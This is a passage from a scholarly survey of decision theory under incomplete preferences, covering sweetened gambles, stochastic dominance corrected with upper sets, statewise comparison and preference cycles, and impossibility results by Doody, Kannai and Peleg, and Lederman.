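When her choice does not affect the probabilities, each state has the same probability under both options. Bader suggests that the comparison was legitimate because of this equality. If so, the agent may also compare A on heads with A+ on tails, since each has a probability of one half.

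Bader also appeals to gambles that depend on independent events. Suppose one coin decides the plain gamble and another decides the sweetened one. In one of the four equally likely results, she would get A+ instead of A, in another B+ instead of B, and in the other two she has no preference between the prizes. Even someone who compares state by state now has a reason to take the sweetened gamble, although each gamble offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as before. It would be odd if the number of coins made the difference. An opponent can reply that it does matter, because the sweetened gamble might give her something she prefers if there are two coins, but cannot if there is only one.

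Francis and Gustafsson offer a different reason, based on what the agent cares about in the outcomes. Suppose that law would pay the graduate 50,000 dollars more than poetry. The plain gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The sweetened gamble reverses the careers and adds a dollar to each salary. Poetry is more fulfilling, which gives the sweetened gamble an advantage on heads and the plain gamble an equal advantage on tails. The plain gamble pays 49,999 dollars more on heads, and the sweetened gamble pays 50,001 dollars more on tails. Overall, the gambles are equal in fulfilment and the sweetened one is better in money, so everything she cares about, taken together, supports the sweetened gamble. She can reach this conclusion without deciding how much pay a fulfilling career is worth.

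### The coin-flip-indifference argument

That reasoning assumes that a consideration on heads can cancel an equal one on tails, which an opponent may not grant. Francis and Gustafsson therefore give a second argument that begins with outcomes the agent can rank. They call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes if she does not mind which of two equally likely states brings which outcome. Their argument has three main premises:

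- Transitivity: her weak preferences are transitive, among gambles as well as outcomes.
- The Sure-Thing Principle: if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, the agent should rank them exactly as she would if she knew that none of those states would occur.
- Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference: if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect she cares about, she is coin-flip indifferent between them.

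Suppose she has a gap between eating an apple and eating an orange, and that eating poison is worse than either in every respect. There are three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second gamble | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third gamble | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth gamble | Orange | Apple | Poison |

The first two gambles both give her the orange in state 2. They differ only in which of two equally likely states gives her the apple and which gives her the poison. She is coin-flip indifferent between those outcomes, so by the Sure-Thing Principle she is indifferent between the two gambles. The next step swaps the orange with the poison, and the last swaps the apple with the poison. She is indifferent at each step, so by Transitivity she is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth.

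Those two gambles both give her poison in state 3. By the Sure-Thing Principle, applied in the other direction, she must therefore be indifferent between them if she knows that state 3 will not occur. One gamble gives her the apple in state 1 and the orange in state 2, and the other gives her the reverse, so she is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, despite the gap.

The agent in Hare's case is indifferent between the plain gamble and the same gamble with the sides of the coin swapped. She prefers the sweetened gamble to the swapped one in both states. So, by Transitivity, she must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

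An opponent could deny the premise of Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference by holding that one gamble is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in every state. But then she could not even say that winning a prize on heads is as good as winning the same prize on tails. Francis and Gustafsson reply that her view would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. They also deny that the premise begs the question, because it covers only pairs of outcomes without a gap, and the doubts about Stochastic Dominance come from cases with gaps.

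Accepting that premise and denying Transitivity is more plausible. At each of the three swaps, the agent compares the poison with a fruit and can say which is better. She has to compare the apple with the orange only when she compares the first gamble with the fourth. Someone who thinks that the reasons relevant to a choice depend on which two options are compared could accept each swap and still have a gap between the first gamble and the fourth. Francis and Gustafsson grant that Transitivity may be less compelling once gaps are allowed, but they find it more compelling than the rule that permits the plain gamble. The Sure-Thing Principle also has critics, chiefly because many people's preferences violate it in a way that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Those critics object to the principle even for agents whose preferences are complete.

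Another objection is that the argument tacitly assumes a way of comparing the fruits. The agent may be indifferent to swapping the apple with the poison because the apple is better than the poison by the same amount on either side of the coin. She could then measure both fruits by how much better each is than the poison, and they would no longer be incomparable. Francis and Gustafsson answer that these amounts need not lie on a single scale. The apple's advantage over the poison can be the same on heads as on tails without being larger than, smaller than or equal to the orange's advantage.

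The premises apply to more than a single coin toss, because any rearrangement of outcomes among equally likely states is a series of swaps. If some outcome can always serve as the poison, the agent should be indifferent to every such rearrangement. She should then prefer one gamble to another whenever some rearrangement of the first is at least as good as the second in every state and better in at least one.

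### Where the usual test fails

The usual formulation of Stochastic Dominance goes further than this, and some of its extra verdicts are wrong. Suppose an agent wants good coffee and a quiet café. Outcome t gives her both, a only the coffee, b only the quiet, and c neither. She prefers t to a and to b, prefers each of those to c, and has a gap between a and b. She must choose between a lottery that gives t or c with equal chances and one that gives a or b with equal chances.

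The first lottery gives her a one-half chance of t, and the second gives her no chance of it. Each gives her a one-half chance of something at least as good as a, because b is not at least as good as a. Each also gives her a one-half chance of something at least as good as b, and both are certain to give her something at least as good as c. So the first lottery passes the usual test, and she is supposed to prefer it.

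But c may be far worse than a or b, and t only slightly better. Suppose that on every admissible utility function t is worth 10, c is worth 0, and a and b are each worth between 7 and 9. The first lottery is then worth 5 and the second at least 7. Stochastic Dominance in its usual form would require her to prefer the first lottery, even though every one of her utility functions ranks it lower. However the outcomes are rearranged across states, the first lottery is also worse than the second whenever it yields c, which is half the time.

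Russell's own version adds an equal chance of t to both lotteries. Suppose a writer wants a café with good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. The first café gives her both two thirds of the time and is closed the rest. The second gives her both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere, each a third of the time. She loses most of a working day if the café is closed, so she may well do better at the second, although the first passes the usual test.

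The mistake came from extending a result about numbers to outcomes in general. If outcomes are sums of money and one lottery passes the usual test against another, there are always two gambles with those probabilities in which the first pays at least as much in every state. Russell finds the general claim in a paper by Kenny Easwaran, and says that Bader and Christian Tarsney repeated it. Francis and Gustafsson also state Stochastic Dominance in the usual form. Their verdict on Hare's case still holds after the correction, because swapping heads and tails in one gamble makes the sweetened gamble better in both states.

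According to Russell, the usual test goes wrong because it treats every standard of success as a single outcome that the agent must equal or beat. But an agent can also have a standard that no single outcome defines, such as "at least good coffee or at least some quiet", which a and b both meet although neither is as good as the other.

### Upper sets and utility functions

The correction is to replace single outcomes with *upper sets*. A set of outcomes is an upper set if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains everything at least as good. One lottery passes the upper-set test against another if it gives at least as high a probability to every upper set. If the reverse is not also true, the agent should prefer it. In the café example there are five upper sets, leaving aside the empty one:

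| Upper set | Chance under t or c | Chance under a or b |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1/2 | 0 |
| t, a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| t, b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| t, a, b | 1/2 | 1 |
| t, a, b, c | 1 | 1 |

The usual test covers every row except the fourth. With that row included, neither lottery passes the test against the other, so the test does not rank them. It doesn't require her to choose a or b, since someone who finds t magnificent and c only a little worse than a or b could reasonably take the risk.

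Mosler and Scarsini (1991) explain in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* that a lottery passes the upper-set test against another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every utility function that never gives a better-ranked outcome a lower number. They credit the general theory to Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977).

To see why, suppose c is worth 0, a is worth 7, b is worth 9 and t is worth 10. Think of these utilities as steps on a staircase. The agent gains 7 if she gets at least a or b, another 2 if she gets b or t, and another 1 if she gets t. A lottery's expected utility is therefore

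7 × P(t, a or b) + 2 × P(t or b) + 1 × P(t).

For the lottery over a and b this is 7 + 1 + 0 = 8, which matches the average of 7 and 9. For the lottery over t and c it is 3.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 5. Each term multiplies the height of a step by the probability of an upper set, so if one lottery gives every upper set at least as high a probability as another does, its total is also at least as high, whatever the heights. Conversely, a function that gives 1 to every outcome in an upper set and 0 to the rest also respects the ranking, and its expected value is the probability of that set. So if one lottery has at least as high an expected value as another under every function that respects the ranking, it also gives every upper set at least as high a probability.

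The usual test amounts to requiring agreement among a smaller class of functions. Mosler and Scarsini describe that class for outcomes with several numerical dimensions. Applied to the café, their description leaves only the functions on which

u(t) − u(a) ≥ u(b) − u(c).

With these functions, quiet adds at least as much value when the coffee is good as when it is bad. The usual test therefore works for someone who treats quiet and good coffee as complements, but not for someone who mostly wants to have at least one of them, which is an ordinary preference.

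### Matching the outcomes

Russell's own repair returns to a form of dominance. In his sense, one lottery stochastically dominates another if their outcomes can be paired, with the right probabilities, so that the first lottery's outcome is at least as good in every pair. Formally, some joint probability distribution over pairs (x, y) must give the first lottery's chances for x and the second's for y, and put all its probability on pairs in which x is at least as good as y. The paired outcomes need not be ones that the actual gambles would yield in the same state of the world. For the scooter tickets, it is enough that half of the red ticket's winning chance can be paired with the whole of the club ticket's.

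With finitely many outcomes, one lottery dominates another exactly when moving probability only from worse outcomes to better ones can turn the second into the first. Start with an even chance of a or b, then move 20 percentage points from a to t and 10 from b to t. This gives a 30 per cent chance of t, 30 per cent of a and 40 per cent of b. The new lottery dominates the old one because t is better than both a and b. Upward moves cannot produce an even chance of t or c, because some probability would have to move down to c. Mosler and Scarsini express the search for suitable moves as a set of linear conditions, so a computer can carry it out.

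Russell proves that pairing and upper sets give the same verdicts whenever the lotteries have finitely or countably many possible outcomes. They can differ when there are uncountably many. Suppose an agent cares about love and money, and even the smallest gain in love matters more to her than any sum of money. Whatever she does, the amount of love in her life will be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She can also pick up a 100-dollar bill, and clearly should.

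But every upper set consists of the outcomes above some level of love, perhaps with some of the outcomes at exactly that level. Money makes a difference only at that exact level, which has probability zero. Every upper set is therefore equally likely whether or not she picks up the bill, so by the upper-set test, leaving it is at least as good as taking it. Russell shows that no pairing supports that conclusion.

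The usual test can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes, even if the ranking has no gaps. Russell imagines uncountably many circles of Heaven and of Hell, completely ranked, with probabilities chosen so that certain damnation passes the test for being at least as good as certain salvation. The upper-set test gets this case right because the circles of Heaven together form an upper set.

### What the corrected test leaves unranked

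Stochastic Dominance in its corrected form no longer ranks the two lotteries if Hare's case is changed slightly. Suppose the plain lottery still gives A or B with equal chances, but the sweetened one gives A+ with a probability of 49 per cent and B+ with a probability of 51 per cent. The sweetened lottery no longer dominates, because it has a slightly lower chance of giving A or A+. Bader acknowledges that such cases need something more, such as weighing the size of an improvement against the lost probability.

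An agent who has admissible utility functions can do that weighing. Suppose each sweetening is worth 1 unit, and A is worth anything from 10 units less than B to 10 units more. The sweetened lottery's advantage is 1 − 0.01 × [u(A) − u(B)], which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Prospectism and the unanimity rule therefore still require her to take it. If she can put no limit on how much better A might be, some admissible function makes A more than 100 units better than B, and the sweetened lottery is worse on that function.

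## Comparing options state by state, and why no ordering can follow the comparisons

Someone who turns down the sweetened gamble in Hare's coin toss can point out that, however the coin lands, she does not prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the other's. Francis and Gustafsson think this is a bad reason, and they call the principle behind it *Statewise Maximality*. It says that an agent may lack a preference for one gamble over another if there is no state in which she prefers the first gamble's outcome.

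Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle about choice. They call an option *competitive* if there is no state in which the agent prefers another option's outcome. According to their principle of *Competitiveness*, she may choose any competitive option, provided that her choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Both gambles in the coin toss are competitive, so she may take either.

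### The case for looking at one state at a time

Bales and colleagues present Competitiveness as a relative of ordinary dominance reasoning. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B and between A+ and B, and must choose between these options:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady option | A+ | A+ |
| Mixed option | A | B |

Ordinary dominance does not settle the choice, because in state 2 she finds neither outcome at least as good as the other. Bales and colleagues still find it intuitive that she must take the steady option, which is better in one state and no worse in the other. The unanimity rule does not explain this intuition, because if B is far above A+ on some admissible utility function, the mixed option has the higher expected utility on that function. They explain it with a principle they call *Strong Competitiveness*, under which the agent must choose a competitive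 option when some options are competitive and others are not.

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody replies that the resemblance to dominance is misleading. If two options are each at least as good as the other in every state, the agent is indifferent between their outcomes in every state. The options then don't differ in any way that matters to her, so if she may take one, she may take the other. But each option can also be no worse than the other in every state because she has a gap between their outcomes. The options may then differ in ways that matter a great deal to her, and she cannot infer that she has equal reason to take either.

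Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues instead from the purpose of expected value. She writes about value but notes that the argument can be restated in terms of preference. People who care about outcomes use expected value because they don't know which option will turn out best. When they do know how the outcomes compare, she thinks, the theory should agree with that knowledge. Her principle, LINK, therefore has two parts. If an agent is rationally certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, she must choose it. If she is rationally certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, she may choose either. Schoenfield writes that a theory that breaks the second part has an "expected-value fetish", and compares it to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when neither is healthier.

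In her main example, a donor has to deliver cash by car to either a free-meals programme or a school arts programme, and neither donation would be better than the other. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase would like a lift east. Every admissible value function gives the trip east a higher expected value, so the unanimity rule requires it. Yet the donor knows that going east will not have a better result than going west, because the lift is too small a benefit to decide between the programmes. LINK allows the donor to drive either way.

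Many people feel that the donor ought to offer the lift. Schoenfield suggests they are relying on a habit that normally serves them well. Usually we can't rule out that two prizes are equally good, or that one is better, and then we should take the option with the extra benefit. She also suggests that driving west might reveal bad character without being the wrong choice. If she is right, this explains the intuition, but people could also have it if it were correct.

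Hare had defended the sweetened gamble by saying that every reason to take the plain one is also a reason to take the sweetened one, which has the extra money as well. Bales and colleagues answer with a case in which such a list of reasons leads to a bad choice. A woman has lost her clothes in a fire, and a charity offers her one of two boxes. A fair coin has determined what they contain:

| | Heads | Tails |
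|---|---|---|
| Right box | Voucher for a suit shop, a suit and $1 | Voucher for a casual shop and $1 |
| Left box | Voucher for a casual shop and a suit | Voucher for a suit shop |

She much prefers a casual voucher with a suit to any outcome that includes the suit-shop voucher, because with those she could dress comfortably most of the time and still impress her bosses at the monthly meeting. So she should take the left box. But each box gives her an even chance of each voucher and an even chance of a suit, and only the right box adds a dollar, so if she counted those prizes as separate reasons, she would have to take the right box. Bales and colleagues conclude that only whole outcomes can provide reasons.

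Their example depends on the suit being worth more with one voucher than with the other. A defender of the sweetened gamble can reply that an extra dollar is worth about the same whichever prize it comes with, so counting it separately causes no error in Hare's case. The example refutes a general principle about reasons, but it doesn't show that Hare was wrong to apply that principle to the coin toss.

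Before siding with prospectism, Hare worked out a theory called *deferentialism*, which permits the plain gamble. As Doody summarises it, the agent may evaluate outcomes with a different utility function in each state, within certain limits. If she uses one that puts A above B+ on heads and another that puts B above A+ on tails, the plain gamble ranks higher. Schoenfield knew of no other published theory consistent with LINK.

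### Deferring to a better-informed self

Another argument for Statewise Maximality appeals to what the agent would prefer if she knew everything. Francis and Gustafsson call it the Argument from Full Information. Applied to the coin toss, it has two premises:

1. The agent can be certain that, with full information, she would not prefer the sweetened gamble.
2. If she can be certain of that, she may lack the preference now.

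Francis and Gustafsson accept the first premise, provided that learning more does not change her preferences among outcomes. They attack the second. One defence of it is that she may always adopt an attitude that she knows her informed self would have. Their counterexample, Chancy Sugar, has no gaps at all:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar on heads | A+ | A |
| Sugar on tails | A | A+ |

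An agent who knew how the coin had landed would not be indifferent between these gambles, but she should be indifferent before she knows. She therefore can't adopt every attitude she would have if she knew, and a defender has to explain which ones she may adopt.

Francis and Gustafsson reject two answers. The first is that she should adopt positive attitudes, such as preferring, but not negative ones, such as not being indifferent. They reject it because "prefers one or the other" seems positive and gives the wrong result in the same case. The second is that she may adopt any attitude that settles what to choose. They reject this because, if she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can be irrational for her to bet.

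A defender can still answer that the agent's informed preference in these cases depends on how the coin lands. After heads, she would prefer one of the Chancy Sugar gambles, and after tails, the other. Her two informed comparisons have in common only that she would not be indifferent. In Hare's case, she would have a gap between the two gambles whichever way the coin landed. The defender can therefore say that she may adopt her informed comparison of two options when it would be the same in every state. This restricted principle avoids both counterexamples and still permits the plain gamble, but it is narrower than Statewise Maximality, which also applies when she would have a preference in some states and a gap in others.

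The idea that final outcomes are what matter can also support the second premise. An agent follows rules about gambles to get outcomes she prefers, and the sweetened gamble is certain not to give her one. To make this precise, Francis and Gustafsson consider having her score each state by how strongly she prefers one gamble's outcome to the other's, with zero for no preference. She would then weight the scores by probability and add them up.

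Statewise Maximality then follows, but so does a requirement that Francis and Gustafsson call *Strict Statewise Maximality*. If she prefers one gamble's outcome in some state that might occur, and disprefers it in none, she must prefer that gamble, because its total is positive.

### Comparisons that run in a circle

One gamble stands above another under the *strict statewise relation* if the agent prefers its outcome in at least one state and prefers the other's outcome in none. Doody calls this predominance.

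If she can rank all the outcomes, the relation is transitive. Suppose gamble f stands above g, and g above h. Because her ranking has no gaps, she finds one outcome at least as good as another exactly when she does not prefer the other. In every state, then, she finds f's outcome at least as good as g's, and g's at least as good as h's, so she finds f's at least as good as h's. In any state where she prefers f's outcome to g's, she also prefers it to h's. Therefore f stands above h.

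Gaps break this argument. An agent may not disprefer A to B, or B to A+, and yet she disprefers A to A+. Francis and Gustafsson use such preferences to construct a cycle:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A+ | B | A |
| G | A | A+ | B |
| H | B | A | A+ |

F stands above G because in state 1 she prefers A+ to A, and in the other two states she has a gap. G stands above H because she prefers its outcome in state 2 and has a gap elsewhere. H stands above F because she prefers its outcome in state 3 and again has a gap elsewhere. If the three states are equally likely, all three gambles are the same lottery, with a one-third chance of each of A+, A and B. An agent who followed the relation would prefer each of these gambles to another version of the same lottery. (Bader had already published an argument of this kind, but Francis and Gustafsson point out that his example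 fails to produce a cycle.)

With sweetened versions of both A and B, two states are enough:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | A+ | B |
| X | A | A+ |
| Y | B+ | A |
| Z | B | B+ |

She prefers A+ to A, which puts W above X because of state 1 and X above Y because of state 2. She prefers B+ to B, which puts Y above Z because of state 1 and Z above W because of state 2. In the other state of each comparison she has a gap, either between A+ and B or between A and B+, as in Hare's case. The cycle does not depend on the probabilities, as long as both states are possible.

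With two states, three gambles cannot form a cycle. Each step requires a state in which she prefers the outcome of the higher-ranked gamble, so two of the three steps would have to rely on the same state. Her preferences among outcomes are transitive, so in the remaining step she would have to rank one gamble above another whose outcome she prefers in that state.

Because of the cycle, the strict statewise relation has no *monotone ranking*, meaning a transitive ranking that places one gamble above another whenever the relation does. Such a ranking would put W above X, X above Y and Y above Z, and so, by transitivity, W above Z. But it would also have to put Z above W, since the relation does. Allowing the ranking to leave some pairs unranked doesn't help, because the relation already orders all four pairs in the cycle.

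Numerical scores fail for the same reason. W would have to score higher than X, X higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than W. No formula that gives each gamble its own number can meet all four requirements, whatever probabilities or attitude to risk it uses.

Suppose the states are equally likely, A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and each sweetening adds 1. Then W and Y each have an expected utility of 7.5, X has 10.5 and Z has 4.5. Ranking the options by expected utility puts X above Y and Y above Z, as the relation does, but reverses the relation's other two comparisons. If A is instead worth 4 and B is worth 10, X and Z swap values. The ranking then matches the relation on those other two comparisons, but puts Y above X and Z above Y.

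### Three ways out

One response is to treat the comparisons as permissions. Statewise Maximality and Competitiveness do not require any of the preferences in the cycle, so an agent who has no preference among W, X, Y and Z complies with both. Doody likewise thinks an agent may choose a gamble that stands above its alternative, but denies that she must prefer it.

Francis and Gustafsson object that his reasons for the permission also seem to be reasons for the preference. A defender can reply that the requirement came from counting a gap as zero, as if the agent were indifferent, when the agent isn't. But this reply gives up Strong Competitiveness, which would require the agent to choose in a circle if someone offered her W and X, then X and Y, and so on. Without Strong Competitiveness, the defender needs another explanation of why the steady option seemed obligatory.

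Competitiveness also does not determine which gamble she may choose when all four are available. Each has another above it, so none is competitive.

Another response is to give up the state-by-state comparison when there are gaps. Bader, and Francis and Gustafsson, take this view. The three-state cycle supports it, since F, G and H differ only in which outcome occurs in which of three equally likely states. Schoenfield identified the drawback that an agent may have to prefer an option that she knows will not turn out better.

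The remaining response is to keep the requirement and accept that rational preferences among gambles can form a cycle. An agent who did so would need some way to choose when every option on the menu is beaten by another.

### Doody's impossibility result

Turning the comparison into a permission avoids the cycle, but the permission can still conflict with other principles. Doody thinks it achieves little to show that Statewise Maximality conflicts with indifference to swapping outcomes between equally likely states, because the best argument for either is an argument against the other. He therefore looks for principles that both sides might accept:

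- Never Worse, Likely Better: if an option is never worse than another and has a more than even chance of being better, the agent need not prefer the other.
- Orthogonal Equipoise: if there is no gap between two options' outcomes in any state, and their advantages over each other are equal when weighted by probability, she should be indifferent between the options.
- Weak Dominance: she must prefer an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some.
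- Transitivity: this covers preference, indifference and combinations of the two.

Orthogonal Equipoise compares outcomes only within a state. When the agent has several admissible utility functions, Orthogonal Equipoise applies only if the weighted advantages are equal under every one.

Doody shows that no theory that allows gaps can satisfy all these principles. His example uses a skiing holiday A, a beach holiday B, a fair coin and a six-sided die. The agent values money linearly and independently of the holidays, and none of the amounts of money below would close the gap between A and B. The short names for the options are not his.

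| | Heads, die 1 | Heads, die 2–6 | Tails, die 1 | Tails, die 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Cash | B + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 |
| Draw | B | B + $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

To show that she must prefer Pay to Cash, Doody first leaves out the money and introduces a gamble that gives both holidays on heads and nothing on tails. Compared with A on heads and B on tails, this gamble adds B on heads and takes B away on tails. Compared with B on heads and A on tails, it adds A on heads and takes A away on tails. Orthogonal Equipoise makes her indifferent in both comparisons, so by transitivity she doesn't mind which side of the coin brings which holiday. Pay gives her 50 cents more than Cash in every state, so she must prefer it.

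She must also prefer Cash to Draw. They give her the same holiday in every state, and a five-sixths chance of $20.25 is worth $16.875, which is less than $17.

Draw is better than Roll by similar reasoning. If the die lands on 1, the two options give her the same thing. If it lands on any other number, Draw gives her 25 cents more, and the only other difference is which side of the coin brings which holiday, which doesn't matter to her.

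By transitivity, she must prefer Pay to Roll. But Roll is never worse than Pay. With probability five sixths, Roll gives her the same holiday and $2.50 more. Otherwise it gives her the other holiday without the $17.50, and she has a gap between that outcome and the one Pay gives her. Under Never Worse, Likely Better, she need not prefer Pay to Roll, which contradicts the chain of preferences.

Doody thinks the most promising responses are to reject Never Worse, Likely Better or to reject transitivity. Prospectism requires the first, and he says its defenders need to explain why the principle seemed right. They can at least explain why they would choose Pay. Pay and Roll both give her an even chance of each holiday, but Pay comes with $17.50 for certain and Roll with $16.67 on average. When the die lands on 1, Roll costs her $17.50, but this loss doesn't count in the state-by-state comparison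 because the holiday changes as well.

Doody recommends that those who compare options state by state give up transitivity, but warns that this may leave an agent open to a series of trades that loses money. Someone who wants to keep both transitivity and the permission could reject Orthogonal Equipoise, but then she could not always treat an extra holiday on heads as making up for the loss of the same holiday on tails. Like the poison in Francis and Gustafsson's argument, the gamble with both holidays on heads is comparable with both ends of a chain whose ends are not directly comparable with each other.

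### When only the possible outcomes are known

An agent may know which outcomes an option could have but know nothing about their probabilities and have no description of the states. She then has to rank sets of outcomes. Kannai and Peleg (1984) studied this problem because it arises in voting. If an election can end in a tie, a voter who has ranked the candidates may also need to compare one set of tied winners with another.

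They assume a complete ranking of the outcomes without ties, and propose two axioms:

- The Gärdenfors principle: adding an outcome that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes it worse.
- Monotonicity: if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse the preference, although it may produce a tie.

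Kannai and Peleg prove that with six or more outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of all the non-empty sets of outcomes satisfies both axioms. Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, notes that six is the smallest number for which this holds, because Bandyopadhyay showed in 1988 that such a ranking always exists for five or fewer.

The proof begins by showing that every set is as good as the set containing only its worst and best members. With the outcomes numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), consider the set {1, 2, 3, 4}. By the Gärdenfors principle, {4} is better than {2, 3, 4}. Adding 1 to both shows that {1, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Similarly, {1, 2, 3} is better than {1}, and adding 4 to both shows that {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}. The two sets are therefore equally good.

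Compare {4} with {2, 5}. If {4} were better, adding 1 to both would make {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. Filling in the middle outcomes, {1, 2, 3, 4} would be at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which contradicts the Gärdenfors principle. Since the ranking is complete, {2, 5} must be at least as good as {4}, and so better than {3}. Adding 6 to both then makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}. Filling in the middle again, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. This also contradicts the Gärdenfors principle, because the first set only adds an outcome worse than all the others.

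This impossibility has a different cause from the cycle among W, X, Y and Z, which came from gaps between outcomes and remained even when the ranking of gambles was allowed to have gaps. Kannai and Peleg assume no gaps between outcomes, and the contradiction comes from requiring a complete ranking of sets. Without that requirement, the agent can satisfy both axioms by ranking one set at least as high as another exactly when its worst member is at least as good as the other's worst and its best member is at least as good as the other's best. This leaves a gap between {4} and {2, 5}, so the proof cannot continue.

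That solution fails if monotonicity must preserve strict preferences. Maly reports that Barberà and Pattanaik proved in 1984 that this stronger axiom conflicts with the Gärdenfors principle for as few as three outcomes. Since {1, 2} is better than {1}, adding 3 to both makes {1, 2, 3} better than {1, 3}. Since {3} is better than {2, 3}, adding 1 to both makes {1, 3} better than {1, 2, 3}. Leaving other sets unranked cannot remove this contradiction, which arises even though the agent can rank every outcome.

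## Refusing to prefer a lottery when none of its outcomes is preferred

The case for turning down the sweetened gamble in Hare's coin toss depends on comparing outcomes within each state. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a weaker principle that does not mention states. Under *Negative Dominance*, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This allows her to prefer the sweetened gamble, because she prefers A+, one of its possible outcomes, to A, a possible outcome of the plain gamble, even though the two occur on different sides of the coin.

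Lederman's main example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges. Here (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means keeping what she has. She wants more of both fruits, so she prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0). But she has a gap between (0, 0) and (4, −2), and between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). Someone offers her a lottery with an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4).

On average, the lottery gives her (4 − 2)/2 = 1 apple and (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 orange. If she values each extra apple or orange as much as the last, and neither seeks nor avoids risk, it seems that the lottery should be as good to her as (1, 1), and so better than (0, 0). But Negative Dominance rules out preferring the lottery to (0, 0), because she prefers neither trade to (0, 0). She may still accept the lottery, just as she may accept either trade.

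### Why the outcomes might be all that matters

The consumer ends up with only one of the lottery's outcomes. If she doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake, any preference for the lottery has to come from what she might win, and she prefers none of the possible winnings to what she already has.

The principle is hard to dispute when preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences prefers no outcome of one lottery to any outcome of another, then the worst outcome of the second is at least as good for her as the best outcome of the first. No plausible theory would have her prefer the first. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use a slightly weaker version of the principle in *Share the Sugar* to argue that value has no gaps. They defend it by arguing that someone who knows all the chances, and whose preferences match the values of the outcomes, could not have a reason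 for the first lottery that defeats her reasons for the second.

Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, adds an argument from a choice among three options. Suppose the consumer can keep what she has, take (4, −2) or take (−2, 4). She has no preference among them and may choose any. Someone then replaces the two trades with a coin toss between them. If she must now prefer the toss to keeping what she has, then she has a preference for trading that she lacked when she could pick either trade herself.

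A follower of Levi's E-admissibility can deny that she was free to keep what she had. If an apple is worth a to her and an orange b, the trades are worth 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a. These sum to 2a + 2b, which is positive whenever a and b are, so at least one trade is better than making no trade. Keeping what she has is therefore never the best of the three options, and E-admissibility excludes it even without the coin toss. Lederman finds this implausible because the agent may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available.

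Lederman also thinks that averaging each fruit separately goes wrong because it ignores which quantities come together. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) has the same average as the original lottery, (1, 1), but could give the consumer four of both fruits. In the original lottery, she can gain four of one fruit only by losing two of the other. Lederman thinks she could reasonably prefer the new lottery to (0, 0) without preferring the original one to (0, 0).

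### The conflict with Independence

If averaging were the only way to reach the preference for the lottery, a defender of Negative Dominance could simply reject averaging. Lederman's main result is that Independence leads to the same preference from a much weaker starting point. He proves that no transitive preferences among lotteries can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Pareto: if one outcome has at least as many apples and at least as many oranges as another, it is at least as good.
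- Converse Pareto: one outcome is at least as good as another only if it has at least as many of both fruits.
- Unidimensional Expectations: if a lottery's outcomes differ in the quantity of only one fruit, she is indifferent between the lottery and getting its average for certain.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries, in the same proportion, with any third does not change how they compare.
- Negative Dominance.

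The consumer in the example values each fruit linearly and is neutral about risk, so Unidimensional Expectations follows. It does not apply to the lottery over the two trades, because the outcomes of that lottery differ in both fruits.

The proof uses two lotteries based on a fair four-sided die:

| Roll | Starting lottery | Improved lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
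| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

Unidimensional Expectations implies that she is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, and likewise for four oranges. The starting lottery is an even mixture of these two lotteries, so Independence and transitivity imply that she is also indifferent between it and (0, 0).

The improved lottery adds four oranges to the outcome of roll 2 and four apples to the outcome of roll 4. Pareto and its converse imply that she prefers each new outcome to the one it replaces. Independence then implies that she prefers the improved lottery to the starting one, and therefore to (0, 0).

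We can also group the improved lottery's outcomes differently. Rolls 2 and 3 each give her four oranges and take either four apples or none. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of those two outcomes is exactly as good as (−2, 4). Rolls 1 and 4 each give her four apples and take either four oranges or none, so an even chance of those is exactly as good as (4, −2). By Independence, the improved lottery is exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2).

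She must therefore prefer the lottery between the two trades to (0, 0). By Converse Pareto, she prefers neither trade to (0, 0), so this preference violates Negative Dominance.

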